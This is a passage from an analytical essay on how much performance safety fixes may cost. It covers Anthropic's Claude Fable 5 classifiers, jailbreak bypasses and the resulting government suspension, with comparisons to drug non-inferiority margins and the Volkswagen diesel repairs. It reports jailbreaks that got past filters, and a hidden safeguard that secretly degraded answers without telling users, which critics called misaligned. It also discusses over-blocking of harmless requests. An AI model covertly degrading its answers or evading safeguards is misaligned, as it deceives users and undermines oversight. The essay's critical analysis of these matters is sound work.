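| Only what looks clearly dangerous | 500 | 100 | Less than 1 |
| Ambiguous requests as well | 9,000 | 20 | About 106 |
| The safety margin as well | 49,000 | 4 | 2,500 |
| Everything | 999,000 | 0 | 237,500 |

Each step catches fewer dangerous requests than the one before and blocks many more harmless ones. In this example, the safety margin is worth having if a missed dangerous request is more than 2,500 times as bad as a needless fallback. That is easy to believe when the request is for help with a biological weapon, but probably isn't true when it involves a minor software flaw. A company therefore has good reason to vary the margin by subject.

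The margin also protects against jailbreaks, which are ways of tricking a model or its filters into allowing what they should block. Many jailbreaks are only slightly effective. If one gets a request inside the margin past the filter, the attacker gains an answer that was almost certainly harmless. Anthropic distinguished such minor jailbreaks from narrow harmful ones, which unlock one specific dangerous behaviour, and from universal ones, which unlock a whole class. A wide margin helps most against minor jailbreaks. The example's figure of 2,500 leaves out this benefit, so it somewhat overstates the margin's downside.

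Tests before the launch suggested that the filters were strong but not perfect. Participants in an outside bug bounty found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours. According to Mowshowitz's summary, the UK's AI Security Institute got further, taking a few hours to get an answer to a single question about attacking computers and two days to extend that to longer tasks done by an agent.

### The hidden safeguard

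People complained about false positives immediately, including some who liked the model. Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic the month before, found the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch", as Goldman reported. But a paragraph in the 319-page system card caused far more anger.

Anthropic described a fourth safeguard, aimed at people who were using Fable 5 to build competing frontier models. It made the answers less useful, for example by changing the user's prompt or adjusting the model's internal signals, without switching models or telling the user. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original text, which Anthropic has since replaced. The company estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

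That figure covers only the hidden safeguard and is a share of traffic, so it is separate from the 5% of sessions. If the affected organisations had used Fable 5 about as much as the average customer, the safeguard would have weakened roughly 30% of their answers. Companies that build AI models probably use Fable 5 much more than average, which would make the true share lower.

In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, accepted that Anthropic was entitled to run the visible filters, though they were annoying. But Lambert objected to making a model less intelligent without telling the user, and called the result "categorically misaligned AI". Since the visible filters showed that Anthropic could have told users, Lambert suspected that the company was protecting its lead over competitors. Jeremy Howard of the research group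 Fast AI similarly argued that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while hindering others who tried to do the same.

Anthropic defended hiding the safeguard by arguing that this kept it narrow. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a post in which the company explained that people can probe a visible safeguard. Attackers can learn from each notice which requests trigger the filter, so it has to be harder to get around, and therefore wider. An invisible safeguard doesn't give attackers this information, and Anthropic said it could launch one quickly with very few false positives.

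By late evening on June 10, US time, the company had given in and apologised. It said it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and promised that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8. In *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, ClaudeDevs warned that there would be more false positives while the company improved the classifier. The revised system card describes the new fallback but no longer estimates how much traffic it affects.

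The reversal increased the number of blocked requests but was still an improvement. Mowshowitz explained that a hidden safeguard affecting 0.03% of requests can make many more people doubt their answers, because none of them can tell whether they are affected. A visible safeguard that fires ten times as often leaves everyone else with an answer they can trust. Hiding the loss of performance also prevents outsiders from measuring it. A researcher who tests Fable 5 on building AI systems can't tell whether a poor score comes from the model or from a hidden safeguard, and a company can hardly claim that its customers have accepted a capability regression they couldn't see.

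Anthropic still had a legitimate interest in stopping competitors from copying its work, and Mowshowitz defended that too. But the company stood to gain from a restriction it called a safety measure, and it admitted that it was uncertain how severe the risk from faster AI development was. Needless blocks on cybersecurity or biology requests cost the company sales, which gives it some reason to keep the filter narrow. That reason is much weaker when the people who lose access are its rivals.

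### The government order

On Friday, June 12, three days after the launch, the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from both models, Kahn (2026) reported that night in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*. The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm and covered foreigners inside the United States, including the company's employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig wrote in *AI company Anthropic suspends access to Claude Fable 5* that a US official had confirmed the order, which the firm described as the first known US use of export controls of this kind.

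The cause was a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software vulnerabilities and had written code to show how an attacker could use one of them.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people. It argued that every company's safeguards have some narrow weakness, so the same standard would stop nearly all new releases. It also complained that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic supported letting the government block unsafe models, but only under a law with a fair and open process.

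After two weeks of further tests, the company argued that the report had revealed nothing dangerous. Less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If so, the bypass had reached only into the safety margin.

The government still had reasons to be cautious. In April, Anthropic had withheld an earlier Mythos model from the public because of its hacking ability, and now a model of the same class was in general use with a known gap in its filter. Even if the gap let through only harmless work at first, it might lead to something worse, and after three days nobody could be sure whether it would. These concerns justify a short suspension better than they justify an order without published reasons, because outsiders could not judge whether the evidence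 was good enough.

Anthropic trained another classifier to close the gap. The government let a group of US organisations return to Mythos 5 on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 came back on July 1. The new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but this is little evidence of how it would handle other techniques. It also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic did not say how many more.

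In effect, the government set the safety floor and Anthropic decided how much performance to give up to reach it. The order did not require a particular filter, but the model could not return until officials were satisfied, and Anthropic worked closely with them to build the new classifier. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extremely strong. Anthropic does not mention a numerical floor or a limit on the extra false positives in its account.

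That left programmers in a poor position. Anthropic had a strong reason to accept an imprecise filter, because doing so would return its best model to the market. The officials were responsible for national security, not for how well the model debugged code. If Anthropic is right that the technique gave attackers nothing new, programmers lost some performance for almost no gain in safety.

The suspension was a much larger loss. For 19 days, every Fable 5 user had to use something else, and Opus 4.8 was still available. At a steady level of use, a filter that sends 5% of sessions to Opus 4.8 would take 380 days to affect as many sessions. If a narrower margin makes a shutdown more likely, a company that considers only false positives when choosing a filter can underestimate the value of a wide margin. In this case, though, the widest margin Anthropic had ever used did not prevent a shutdown.

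Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others then began drafting a common scale for the severity of a jailbreak, based on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily other people can find it. By Anthropic's description, the June technique would score low on at least the first criterion. A shared scale would give a government firmer grounds for action than one alarming report, but the proposal did not yet include a score that should lead to a recall, and companies that sell the models were writing it. Anthropic also promised officials earlier access to its models and safeguards.

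### The biology update of August 7

Fable 5 came back with its broad biology filter, which Anthropic narrowed in August. The company rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, asked internal and outside experts for comments, produced new training examples from the rules and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, biology fallbacks dropped by about 85%. Users could ask Fable 5 about lab results, symptoms and school biology, and doctors could get more help with clinical work. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a fallback model, by then the newer Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research.

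Anthropic offered one sentence of evidence that the new classifier still caught dangerous requests, saying it had verified that the classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful content and on research that could be used for good or harm. The announcement does not give the share of dangerous requests that the old and new versions missed, the size of the test or the results of any attempts to trick the new version. It also omits the number of fallbacks before the change, so readers can't work out how many remain.

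Fallbacks can drop sharply because the classifier is better or because the limit is looser. In the invented example above, a company that stops blocking the safety margin reduces false positives by 82%, from 49,000 to 9,000, but misses 20 dangerous requests instead of 4. To outsiders, this would look much like Anthropic's 85% reduction. Anthropic says it did improve the classifier, and its description of the retraining makes this plausible. But its diagram also shows the boundary moving towards the dangerous side, and without a miss rate, nobody outside the company can tell how much each change contributed.

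Later accounts of the same update make the 85% harder to interpret. In August, the figure covered all biology-related fallbacks. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says the safeguards fire 85% less often on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. The first figure could include some dangerous requests that the filter used to catch, and the second leaves out researchers, who had the most to lose.

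Anthropic has a reasonable answer to some of this. Letting a patient ask about a blood test adds very little danger, and a company shouldn't publish details of what its filter misses. But an overall miss rate would be much less useful to an attacker, and Anthropic could have published one here, just as its researchers had published success rates for attacks on the earlier Constitutional Classifiers.

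### Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2

Anthropic narrowed the cybersecurity filter next. With Fable 5.1, at the start of September, it told Claude Code users to expect about 60% fewer interventions per session. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026) that his users had been looking to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions.

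Part of that 60% came from a change in the rules. Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for software vulnerabilities, but not to write code that exploits them. The old rules called for blocking requests to find vulnerabilities, so allowing those requests reduces interventions even if the classifier gets no better at telling requests apart. Finding vulnerabilities was also the main ability in the Amazon report that led to the June order. Anthropic argues that defenders need to find flaws before they can fix them, and notes in the new model's system card that Opus 5 already allowed such searches.

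The company narrowed this filter while the model behind it was getting better at hacking. It published more about its tests than it had for biology in August, reporting that two outside organisations and an automated attack by the security company Gray Swan had produced no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. However, *Review of the CB risk determination*, a critique posted on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that Anthropic had disclosed no independent assessment of Mythos 5.1's chemical and biological risks, although it had given outside groups a version of the model to test for other dangers. The critique argued that an independent check mattered more for these risks because Anthropic's own assessment relied largely on subjective evidence and the company had become less confident in it.

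Published scores give some idea of what the filters have cost. The table compares each Fable model with the Mythos model released alongside it.

| Model | Test | Mythos | Fable | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | SWE-bench Pro | 80.3% | 80.0% | 0.3 |
| Fable 5 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.0% | 84.3% | 3.7 |
| Fable 5.1 | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 60.9% | 55.8% | 5.1 |
| Fable 5.2 | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 75.3% | 74.6% | 0.7 |

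The tests differ, so the last row doesn't show that the loss has shrunk since September. The scores also don't measure the loss for the users whom the filters affect most. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, which covers the versions released in November, reports Mythos 5.2's results on two cybersecurity tests and one protein design test, but not Fable 5.2's. So a security team or a drug company can't tell from that page how much performance it would lose by using the public model.

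### Different limits for different users

Anthropic checks who such customers are and then filters their requests less. Under the Cyber Verification Program, security teams can apply for fuller abilities on Mythos 5.2 and several Opus and Sonnet models. The Life Sciences Verification Program, which Anthropic developed with the US government, gives biologists a version of the filter meant for professional research and leaves the other safeguards in place. A vetted biologist can therefore get an answer from Mythos 5.2 to a question about a virus that a weaker model would answer for everyone else.

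The formula in "Choosing the threshold" supports this. With the example cut-off of about 0.01%, the filter should block virology questions from the general public if one in 2,000 (0.05%) is dangerous. If vetting reduces that to one in 50,000 (0.002%), the filter should let vetted users' questions through. A needless block also does more harm to a professional, whose work may stop, than to someone who is just curious. Both differences favour a looser filter for vetted users, and Anthropic can provide one without weakening the filter for anyone else.

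A single limit for everyone has to be a bad compromise in a subject like this. Under the limit set at launch, Claude Fable 5 gave cancer researchers almost nothing beyond Opus 4.8 in their own field, as the former Anthropic researcher Behnam Neyshabur complained. A limit loose enough for them would have given an attacker the same help.

Vetting can also wrongly exclude a student, a small laboratory or an independent researcher who has a good reason to ask for access but no institution to vouch for them. It can admit the wrong person, or someone using an approved user's stolen password, and this exposes much more than wrongly allowing one request. Anthropic stores Mythos users' data for 30 days by default so that it can look for misuse, which gives some protection. It has published little about how many applicants it rejects. For applicants without an institution behind them, that number matters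 as much as the false-positive rate.

The programmes also give the government a continuing role in deciding who gets the strongest abilities. Anthropic initially released Mythos 5.1 only to a group of US organisations, and was coordinating with officials on access for others in the US and abroad. By November, vetted security teams and life scientists could apply for Mythos 5.2. Neither programme covers people who build AI models, the group that the hidden safeguard had targeted in June.

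## Medicine: margins fixed before the trial

A new drug can be worth having even if it works slightly less well than the old one, because it may be safer or easier to take. Before the main trial, the company testing the new drug has to state how much less effective it may be than the old one. A regulator then judges whether that limit, called the non-inferiority margin, was reasonable.

### How to derive the margin

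Companies run non-inferiority trials mainly for ethical reasons. If an existing drug prevents death or permanent injury, doctors can't give half the patients a placebo, so they compare the new drug with the old one. The trial measures the difference between the two drugs, but it can't show that either works, since both might be useless. The evidence that the old drug works has to come from earlier trials.

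In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which drugs companies may sell. The FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) derives the margin from two quantities. M1 is the whole effect the old drug can be relied on to have. M2 is the most of that effect patients could acceptably lose, and it is normally used as the margin.

Suppose past trials found that an old antibiotic raised the cure rate by 13 percentage points over a placebo, with a 95% confidence interval from 10 to 16. The cautious choice is the bottom of the interval, so M1 is 10 points. Doctors and statisticians then decide what share of the effect, f, the new drug must keep:

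$$M_2 = (1-f) \times M_1$$

If the new drug must keep half of the 10 points, M2 is 5 points. It passes if the whole confidence interval for its loss is below 5 points. The section "Measuring whether a fix stays within the threshold" describes the same kind of test.

A new drug can pass even if the trial shows that it is worse than the old one. This would happen if the interval for the loss ran from 0.5 to 4.5 points.

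The FDA used this method for reteplase, a drug that dissolves blood clots after a heart attack. Earlier trials of an older drug, streptokinase, had found that it lowered the death rate by 2.6 percentage points, or by 2.1 on a cautious reading. The FDA wanted any new drug to keep at least half of the 2.1-point benefit, so the margin, M2, was 1.05 points, which is equivalent to one extra death for every 95 patients. The trial ruled out a loss that large, and the FDA approved reteplase.

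### Why half?

Trials of heart drugs now usually require a new drug to keep half the old one's effect, partly because, as the FDA acknowledges, requiring much more would make the trials impractically large. In the antibiotic example, suppose the true cure rate is 40% for both drugs. To have an 80% chance of passing, the trial needs about 380 patients in each group with a 10-point margin, 1,500 with a 5-point margin and 9,400 with a 2-point margin.

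The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), which was open for comment until May 2026, calls it bad practice to choose an arbitrary margin because it is achievable. It says a company that can't run a large enough trial should admit that it can't prove its case. It also says that keeping a fixed fraction of the existing treatment's effect isn't enough to justify a margin on medical grounds. If an antibiotic raised survival from 20% to 80%, for instance, a rule that a new drug keep half that effect would allow up to 30 extra deaths per 100 patients.

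The two agencies also differ on whether a drug's greater safety can justify a wider margin. The FDA allows a wider margin if the new drug has fewer serious side effects or some other important advantage, or if the harm from a failed treatment is reversible. Under the European draft, a company can't widen the margin based on an expected advantage. It has to demonstrate the advantage in the trial, and regulators can then weigh it against a modest loss of effectiveness.

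The European rule seems better for a safety fix. Developers usually believe that a fix will work, and if they loosen the threshold because of that belief, it stays loose even if the safety gain turns out to be small.

Drug companies have objected to having M2 at all. EFSPI, a federation of statisticians in the European drug industry, argued in comments on the FDA's 2010 draft that ruling out a loss of M1 should be enough, because that shows the new drug works better than a placebo. This would also avoid a subjective decision about how much of the old drug's effect to keep. According to Citeline's *Final Guidance On Non-Inferiority Studies Lacks Industry-Sought Changes*, the FDA didn't redefine M2 in the final version.

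M2 is subjective, as EFSPI said, but without it a company could replace a drug that saves ten lives in every hundred with one that reliably saves only slightly more than none. The FDA cites a 1995 US government statement that a new treatment for a life-threatening or dangerous contagious disease must be as effective as the approved alternatives.

### Where no margin is possible

Sometimes the past trials are too inconsistent to support any value of M1. By 1993, researchers had tested aspirin against a placebo in six large trials of patients who had survived a heart attack. Five of them found fewer deaths with aspirin, but in the largest, 10.9% of the aspirin patients died, compared with 9.7% of those on a placebo. The combined estimate still favoured aspirin, but its confidence interval included zero effect. The FDA concluded that aspirin couldn't be the comparison drug in a non-inferiority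 trial of drugs to prevent these deaths.

The same problem affects drugs for depression, anxiety and several other conditions. These drugs work, but good trials often fail to distinguish them from a placebo. ICH E10, an FDA-adopted international guideline on choosing comparison groups, advises against relying on a non-inferiority result in such cases.

Even a well-supported M1 can be wrong for the new trial, because it assumes the old drug still works as well as it used to. If the antibiotic's true effect has shrunk from 10 points to 8, ruling out a loss of 5 guarantees a benefit of only 3 points, less than half of the old drug's current effect. If it has shrunk to 4, the new drug could pass without working at all.

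Careless trials make this worse. When patients skip their pills or doctors record outcomes inaccurately, the two groups look more alike. That makes it harder for a new drug to succeed in an ordinary trial, but it can help a bad drug pass a non-inferiority trial.

### Who sets the margin, and when

The company proposes a margin and justifies it in the trial's protocol, the written plan for the study. It can ask the regulator for advice first, and the European draft encourages early discussion of some methods. The FDA's guidance isn't binding, so a company may use a margin the agency disagrees with, but it risks spending years on a trial that fails to persuade the reviewers.

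ICH E10 requires the company to choose the margin before the trial and to be "suitably conservative" about it. If the company could wait for the results, it could choose a margin that its drug met. For example, a drug whose interval ended at 5.8 points would fail a margin of 5, but the company could probably find a medical argument for 6. The European draft strongly discourages changing the margin after the trial because it would be hard to prove that the results hadn't influenced the change.

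The FDA is strict about M1 and more flexible about M2. If a trial can't rule out a loss of M1, the new drug may not work at all. But the agency might accept a drug shown to keep at least 48% of the old drug's effect when the target was 50%.

The FDA was more flexible still with Xeloda, a cancer drug tested in two trials. The target was again to keep half of the older treatment's effect on survival. One trial showed that Xeloda lost at most 39% of that effect, but the other showed only that it lost at most 90%. As supporting evidence, the FDA cited Xeloda's better results in shrinking tumours and its close similarity to the older medicine.

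Meeting the margin doesn't guarantee approval either, because the regulator still weighs all the benefits and risks.

### Ximelagatran: a disputed margin

In 2004, AstraZeneca asked the FDA to approve ximelagatran (Exanta), a blood thinner. One proposed use was to prevent strokes in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. The standard drug, warfarin, works well but needs regular blood tests and careful dose adjustment. Ximelagatran came in a fixed dose and didn't need those tests, although AstraZeneca proposed tests for liver damage.

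AstraZeneca's *EXANTA® (ximelagatran) Tablets NDA 21-686 FDA Advisory Committee Briefing Document* (2004) reported that the drug had met its margin in two large trials. The company had decided in advance that the yearly rate of stroke or similar clots could be at most 2.0 percentage points higher on ximelagatran than on warfarin. In SPORTIF V, the trial in which neither patients nor doctors knew who was taking which drug, the rate was 1.6% on ximelagatran and 1.2% on warfarin. The upper limit for the difference was 1.03 points, well within the margin.

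The FDA's reviewers thought the margin was far too wide. Public Citizen's *Testimony on Ximelagatran (Exanta)*, from a consumer group that opposed approval for this use, quotes the agency's medical officer as writing that the margin "was not agreed to by the Agency". AstraZeneca had assumed that 3.1% of warfarin patients would have a stroke or clot each year. The actual rate in SPORTIF V was 1.16%, so a drug with a rate of 3.16%, almost three times as high, would still have fallen within the margin.

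The FDA's 2016 guidance works through the same trial using ratios. Six earlier trials had found that warfarin cut the rate of these events to 0.361 times the rate on a placebo, with an interval from 0.248 to 0.527. At the cautious end of that interval, 0.527, a drug with no effect would produce 1/0.527, or 1.898, times as many events as warfarin. That ratio is M1. Because ratios multiply, keeping half the effect means taking the square root of M1, which gives an M2 of 1.378.

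The table converts each limit using the rate of 1.16% seen on warfarin in SPORTIF V.

| Limit | Largest ratio to warfarin's rate | Extra events per 100 patients a year |
|---|---|---|
| AstraZeneca's margin | 2.72 | 2.00 |
| M1: the whole of warfarin's effect | 1.898 | 1.04 |
| M2: half of warfarin's effect | 1.378 | 0.44 |

AstraZeneca's margin was almost twice the whole effect warfarin could be relied on to have. In SPORTIF V, the ratio was 1.39 (interval 0.91 to 2.12). Since 2.12 is above both M1 and M2, the trial couldn't rule out that ximelagatran had no effect in these patients.

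The 2-point margin would have been too wide even at the 3.1% stroke rate that AstraZeneca expected, because M2 would have been about 1.2 points. The low actual rate made the problem worse because the margin was fixed in points. A margin written as a ratio would have tightened automatically.

AstraZeneca had a better case than SPORTIF V alone suggests. In the other trial, SPORTIF III, ximelagatran patients had fewer strokes and clots than warfarin patients. The ratio was 0.71, with an upper limit of 1.06, below even M2. Albers, Diener and colleagues, who had run both trials, objected in *Trials and Tribulations of Noninferiority* that critics had neglected SPORTIF III and the combined results.

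An average of the two trials' results, weighted by precision, gives a ratio of about 0.97 with an upper limit of 1.30, so the drug would pass. But the results differed by more than chance would usually produce, and patients and doctors in SPORTIF III knew which drug they were using. An average that allows for such differences, as the FDA's estimate for warfarin did, has an upper limit of about 1.9, roughly equal to M1. The evidence was therefore less unfavorable to the drug than the reviewers implied, but too weak to settle the matter.

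The FDA's outside advisers voted 11 to 1 that Exanta's benefits did not outweigh its risks for atrial fibrillation, according to BioCentury's *Exanta strikes out* (2004). The trial's margin was only part of the reason. Healio (2004) reported that the panel rejected the drug on safety grounds, because about one patient in 2,000 might develop liver failure. The FDA then declared the application "not approvable", according to The Pink Sheet's *AstraZeneca’s Exanta “Not Approvable” At FDA*. European regulators had already allowed the drug on the market.

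AstraZeneca fixed its margin before the trial and kept to it, as the rules require. That prevented the company from choosing a margin to fit its results, but it didn't ensure that the margin was reasonable. The company needed somebody outside to check the margin before it enrolled thousands of patients.

Regulators can disagree among themselves too. When the FDA considered rivaroxaban (Xarelto) for the same condition, the warfarin patients in the drug's trial had not received the best possible treatment. Citeline's *Xarelto Approval For AF Stroke Risk Reduction Tested FDA's Comparative Efficacy Powers* reports that the medical reviewers wanted new drugs to match existing ones "used skillfully". Their superiors would refuse approval only if a drug was clearly inferior, and the superiors' view prevailed. The reviewers had a point, since a drug can look good only because its competitor was used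 badly.

### Change control plans for medical AI

A drug stays the same after approval, but the maker of a medical AI program may want to retrain it every few months. If every update needed a new application, improvements and safety fixes would both arrive late. The FDA therefore lets makers ask for permission for updates in advance through a predetermined change control plan.

The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a device maker describe the changes it intends to make, how it will develop, test and introduce them, and what effects they may have. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. Once the agency authorises the plan, the maker can release the listed updates without a new application.

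The maker also writes down acceptance criteria, the results an update must achieve. A change needs a new application if it isn't in the plan or can't meet these criteria, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025). The guidance is only advice, but an authorised plan becomes part of the device's official description, and the maker must follow it exactly.

Suppose a program looks for strokes on brain scans. Its plan allows retraining on images from new scanners, provided the program still detects at least 90% of strokes and correctly clears at least 85% of healthy patients. A retrained version detects 94% of strokes but clears only 83% of healthy patients. The maker may believe that catching more strokes is worth the extra false alarms, and it may be right, but it can't make that decision alone. It has to keep the old version, improve the new one or apply to the FDA again.

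Fibresolve, a program that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease called idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, has already gone through an update of this kind. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes the rules for the update. The new version had to meet the targets set for the original device on sensitivity (the share of patients with the disease that it identifies) and specificity (the share of patients without it that it correctly clears). The maker had to keep the test patients separate from those used in training and check that the update was not unacceptably worse than the previous version for any of the patient groups it compared.

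These checks cover some of each other's weaknesses. The original targets stay fixed, so a long series of updates can't push overall performance below them. But if the current version does much better than its targets, an update could lose most of that advantage and still pass. The comparison with the previous version should catch a large loss in a patient group, though small losses could still add up, as in biocreep.

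*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found that only 28 of the 168 AI devices the agency authorised in 2024 (16.7%) had such plans. More than half of the 28 were in radiology, where a program often has a narrow task and doctors can check its answers against a diagnosis.

### What AI companies could borrow

An AI company that sets a limit of one percentage point has chosen something like M2 without first working out M1. To find M1, it would need to know how much better its model is than what users would otherwise have, such as an older model. If the model in the worked example scores 80.0% and the best alternative scores 78%, a loss of 0.8 points removes 40% of the model's advantage, compared with 4% if the alternative scores 60%.

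On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Claude Fable 5's filters removed 3.7 of the 5.3 points by which the unfiltered model beat Opus 4.8. That is 70% of the advantage, so on this small test Fable 5 would have failed a rule that required it to keep at least half. Describing the loss as "3.7 points" understates it for a programmer who had paid for the better model.

Unlike drug companies, AI companies don't have to assume that an effect measured years ago still holds, because they can run the older model on the same tasks and on the same day as the new one without denying anyone treatment.

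AI companies can also copy a safeguard from drug trials that compare a new drug with both a placebo and a drug known to work. If such a trial can't distinguish the known drug from the placebo, it can't reveal much about the new one either. A company could similarly include a version of its model that it has deliberately made slightly worse. If the test doesn't detect that loss, passing the same test is very little evidence that a safety fix has preserved performance.

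Fixing the regression threshold beforehand would take little effort too. A company could give an outside evaluator its threshold, its list of tests and its reasons before running the tests. Nobody would have to publish them immediately, and the evaluator could later confirm whether the company had changed the threshold. The ximelagatran case suggests that the evaluator should also be free to object to the threshold at the start.

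### Where the comparison fails

Drug trials are possible because doctors largely agree on what they want to prevent. A stroke is bad for everyone, for example, and a trial can count strokes. A general-purpose AI model writes programs, explains contracts and comforts people, so there is no single outcome to count. One person might find a shorter answer worse, while another might prefer it. The company could set a margin for each use, but it would still have to decide which uses mattered most, and it couldn't learn that from past trials.

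The method should work better for narrower products, such as a coding agent that either fixes the fault or doesn't, or a filter that either blocks a harmless question or lets it through. A change control plan for a biology filter could list the kinds of retraining allowed, the largest share of dangerous requests the filter may miss, and the largest share of ordinary biology questions it may block. Anthropic's August 2026 update to Fable 5's filter would have suited such a plan, since the company had intended from the start to narrow the filter.

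Emergencies would be harder to plan for. When someone finds a new way around a filter, the company may need to start blocking far more requests than the plan allows within hours. A plan could permit that for a limited time, say 30 days, after which the company would have to return to the agreed limit or ask for a new one.

It would also need an agency with a role like the FDA's. The FDA has legal authority over devices, staff who can evaluate the evidence and the power to reject them. No agency has that role in judging the usefulness of general-purpose AI models.

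If a new drug is less effective, a doctor can usually keep prescribing the old one. An AI company tends to replace the old version for everybody, so users who lose something they depend on often can't go back. That argues for a stricter limit than half of the old benefit. On the other hand, when a new drug fails its trial, patients still have a treatment that works, whereas rejecting a safety fix leaves a known danger in place.

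## Cars, batteries and nuclear plants: thresholds set by regulators and courts

Unlike a new drug, which has to pass its trial before patients depend on it, cars, phones and power stations often need a safety fix years after they were sold. By then the buyer has already paid for the performance that the fix may take away. US regulators and courts have handled that loss in several ways, and some of the most detailed terms come from the Volkswagen diesel scandal.

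### How regulators approved the Volkswagen repairs

In autumn 2015, US regulators accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that weakened their emissions controls. The cars emitted more nitrogen oxides than the law allowed, and these gases damage the lungs. A repair would mainly protect people outside the car, while the owner would bear any loss of power or fuel economy.

The federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the California Air Resources Board (CARB) had to approve each repair. For one group of large cars from 2009 and 2010, EPA's *Approved Emissions Modification* (2018) lists what the agencies examined, including test data, software files, diagnostic systems, durability results and the planned notice to owners. The agencies also tested four repaired cars themselves. Volkswagen then had ten days to tell owners that the repair was available.

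EPA's *Documents Related to Volkswagen Violations for Model Years 2009-2016* records that the agencies rejected a repair for 2012 to 2014 Passats with manual transmissions, four months after approving one for the automatic version.

### A price for lost performance

A separate agreement between Volkswagen and its customers set the limit on lost performance. The *Consumer and Reseller Dealership 3.0-Liter Class Action Settlement Agreement and Release (Amended)* (2017), filed in a federal court in California, covered about 80,000 cars with 3.0-litre engines. Lawyers for the two sides negotiated it with the help of Robert Mueller, a former director of the FBI, and the court had to approve it.

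Volkswagen promised that its repair for the newer cars, from 2013 to 2016, would not cause "Reduced Performance", which meant any of these:

- a drop of more than 3 miles per gallon in fuel economy, calculated with the EPA's formula
- a drop of more than 5% in peak horsepower
- a drop of more than 5% in peak torque, the engine's turning force

If the repair did not meet the promised limits, Volkswagen owed $500 for each affected car. The company took the measurements itself, following industry standards, and had to report the results to owners. If the repair made a car substantially worse than the limits allowed, the owners' lawyers could ask the court for more.

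Volkswagen could exceed this regression threshold by paying the cars' owners. Each owner would get a flat $500, whether the car lost 3.1 miles per gallon or 5, unless the court added to it.

Setting the limit in miles per gallon made it stricter for more efficient cars. For an owner who drives 12,000 miles a year and pays $3 a gallon, a drop from 22 to 19 miles per gallon uses an extra 86 gallons a year, worth $258, so $500 would cover about two years. A drop from 30 to 27 uses only 44 extra gallons, worth $133. A limit in gallons per 100 miles would have allowed every car the same increase in fuel use over a given distance.

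The US agreement's definition of reduced performance also left out changes that drivers might notice more than a few lost horsepower. In a booklet for Canadian owners of the 2013–2015 Q7, Volkswagen's Audi subsidiary described the effects of a repair that US regulators had approved. The engine might sound different while warming up, and drivers might have to brake harder downhill. Some cars would use 40% more diesel exhaust fluid on average, which the car uses to break down nitrogen oxides, so their owners would have to refill it more often.

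Audi also warned that fuel consumption would rise by up to 1.6 litres per 100 kilometres. A car that starts at 22 miles per gallon would lose about 2.9 miles per gallon, just inside the US limit. But part of the increase came from a change in how Canada rates fuel consumption, so the repair raised consumption by less than Audi's figure.

A later settlement with Mercedes-Benz, also over diesel emissions, matched the payment to the loss more closely. According to Webster (2020), owners could get between $325 and $650 for reduced performance, depending on how large the reduction was, and another $75 if they had to refill the exhaust fluid more often. These payments were in addition to the $3,290 that most current owners were expected to get if they accepted the repair.

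### What Volkswagen had to tell owners

Under the 3.0-litre agreement, Volkswagen's notices had to describe in plain language every reasonably predictable effect of a repair, including changes in reliability, fuel economy, noise, vibration and handling. The EPA and CARB had the final say on the wording. Volkswagen also had to keep each notice online for at least ten years, so that an owner or a later buyer could find it by entering the car's identification number.

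In a related case in November 2017, the agencies rejected part of a repair for some smaller cars from 2009, and EPA (2017) called the notice that owners had received "materially misleading and inaccurate". Volkswagen had ten days to submit a corrected notice if it wanted to propose a new remedy. The notice had to explain that the work involved taking the transmission apart and describe any effect on performance. The agencies approved a repair for some of the 2009 cars seven weeks later.

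Owners needed accurate notices because they had a choice. Those with older 3.0-litre cars could have them repaired or sell them back to Volkswagen. Owners of newer 3.0-litre cars could claim half their compensation at the start, but usually got the rest only after the repair.

### When the safety standard gave way

Volkswagen said it knew of no practical way to make its older 3.0-litre cars, from 2009 to 2012, meet their original emissions standard without reducing their performance and causing an unacceptable delay. The agencies agreed to consider repairs that would lower emissions but probably leave them above that standard. Volkswagen had to offer to buy the cars back and pay $225 million to offset the extra pollution from its 3.0-litre cars.

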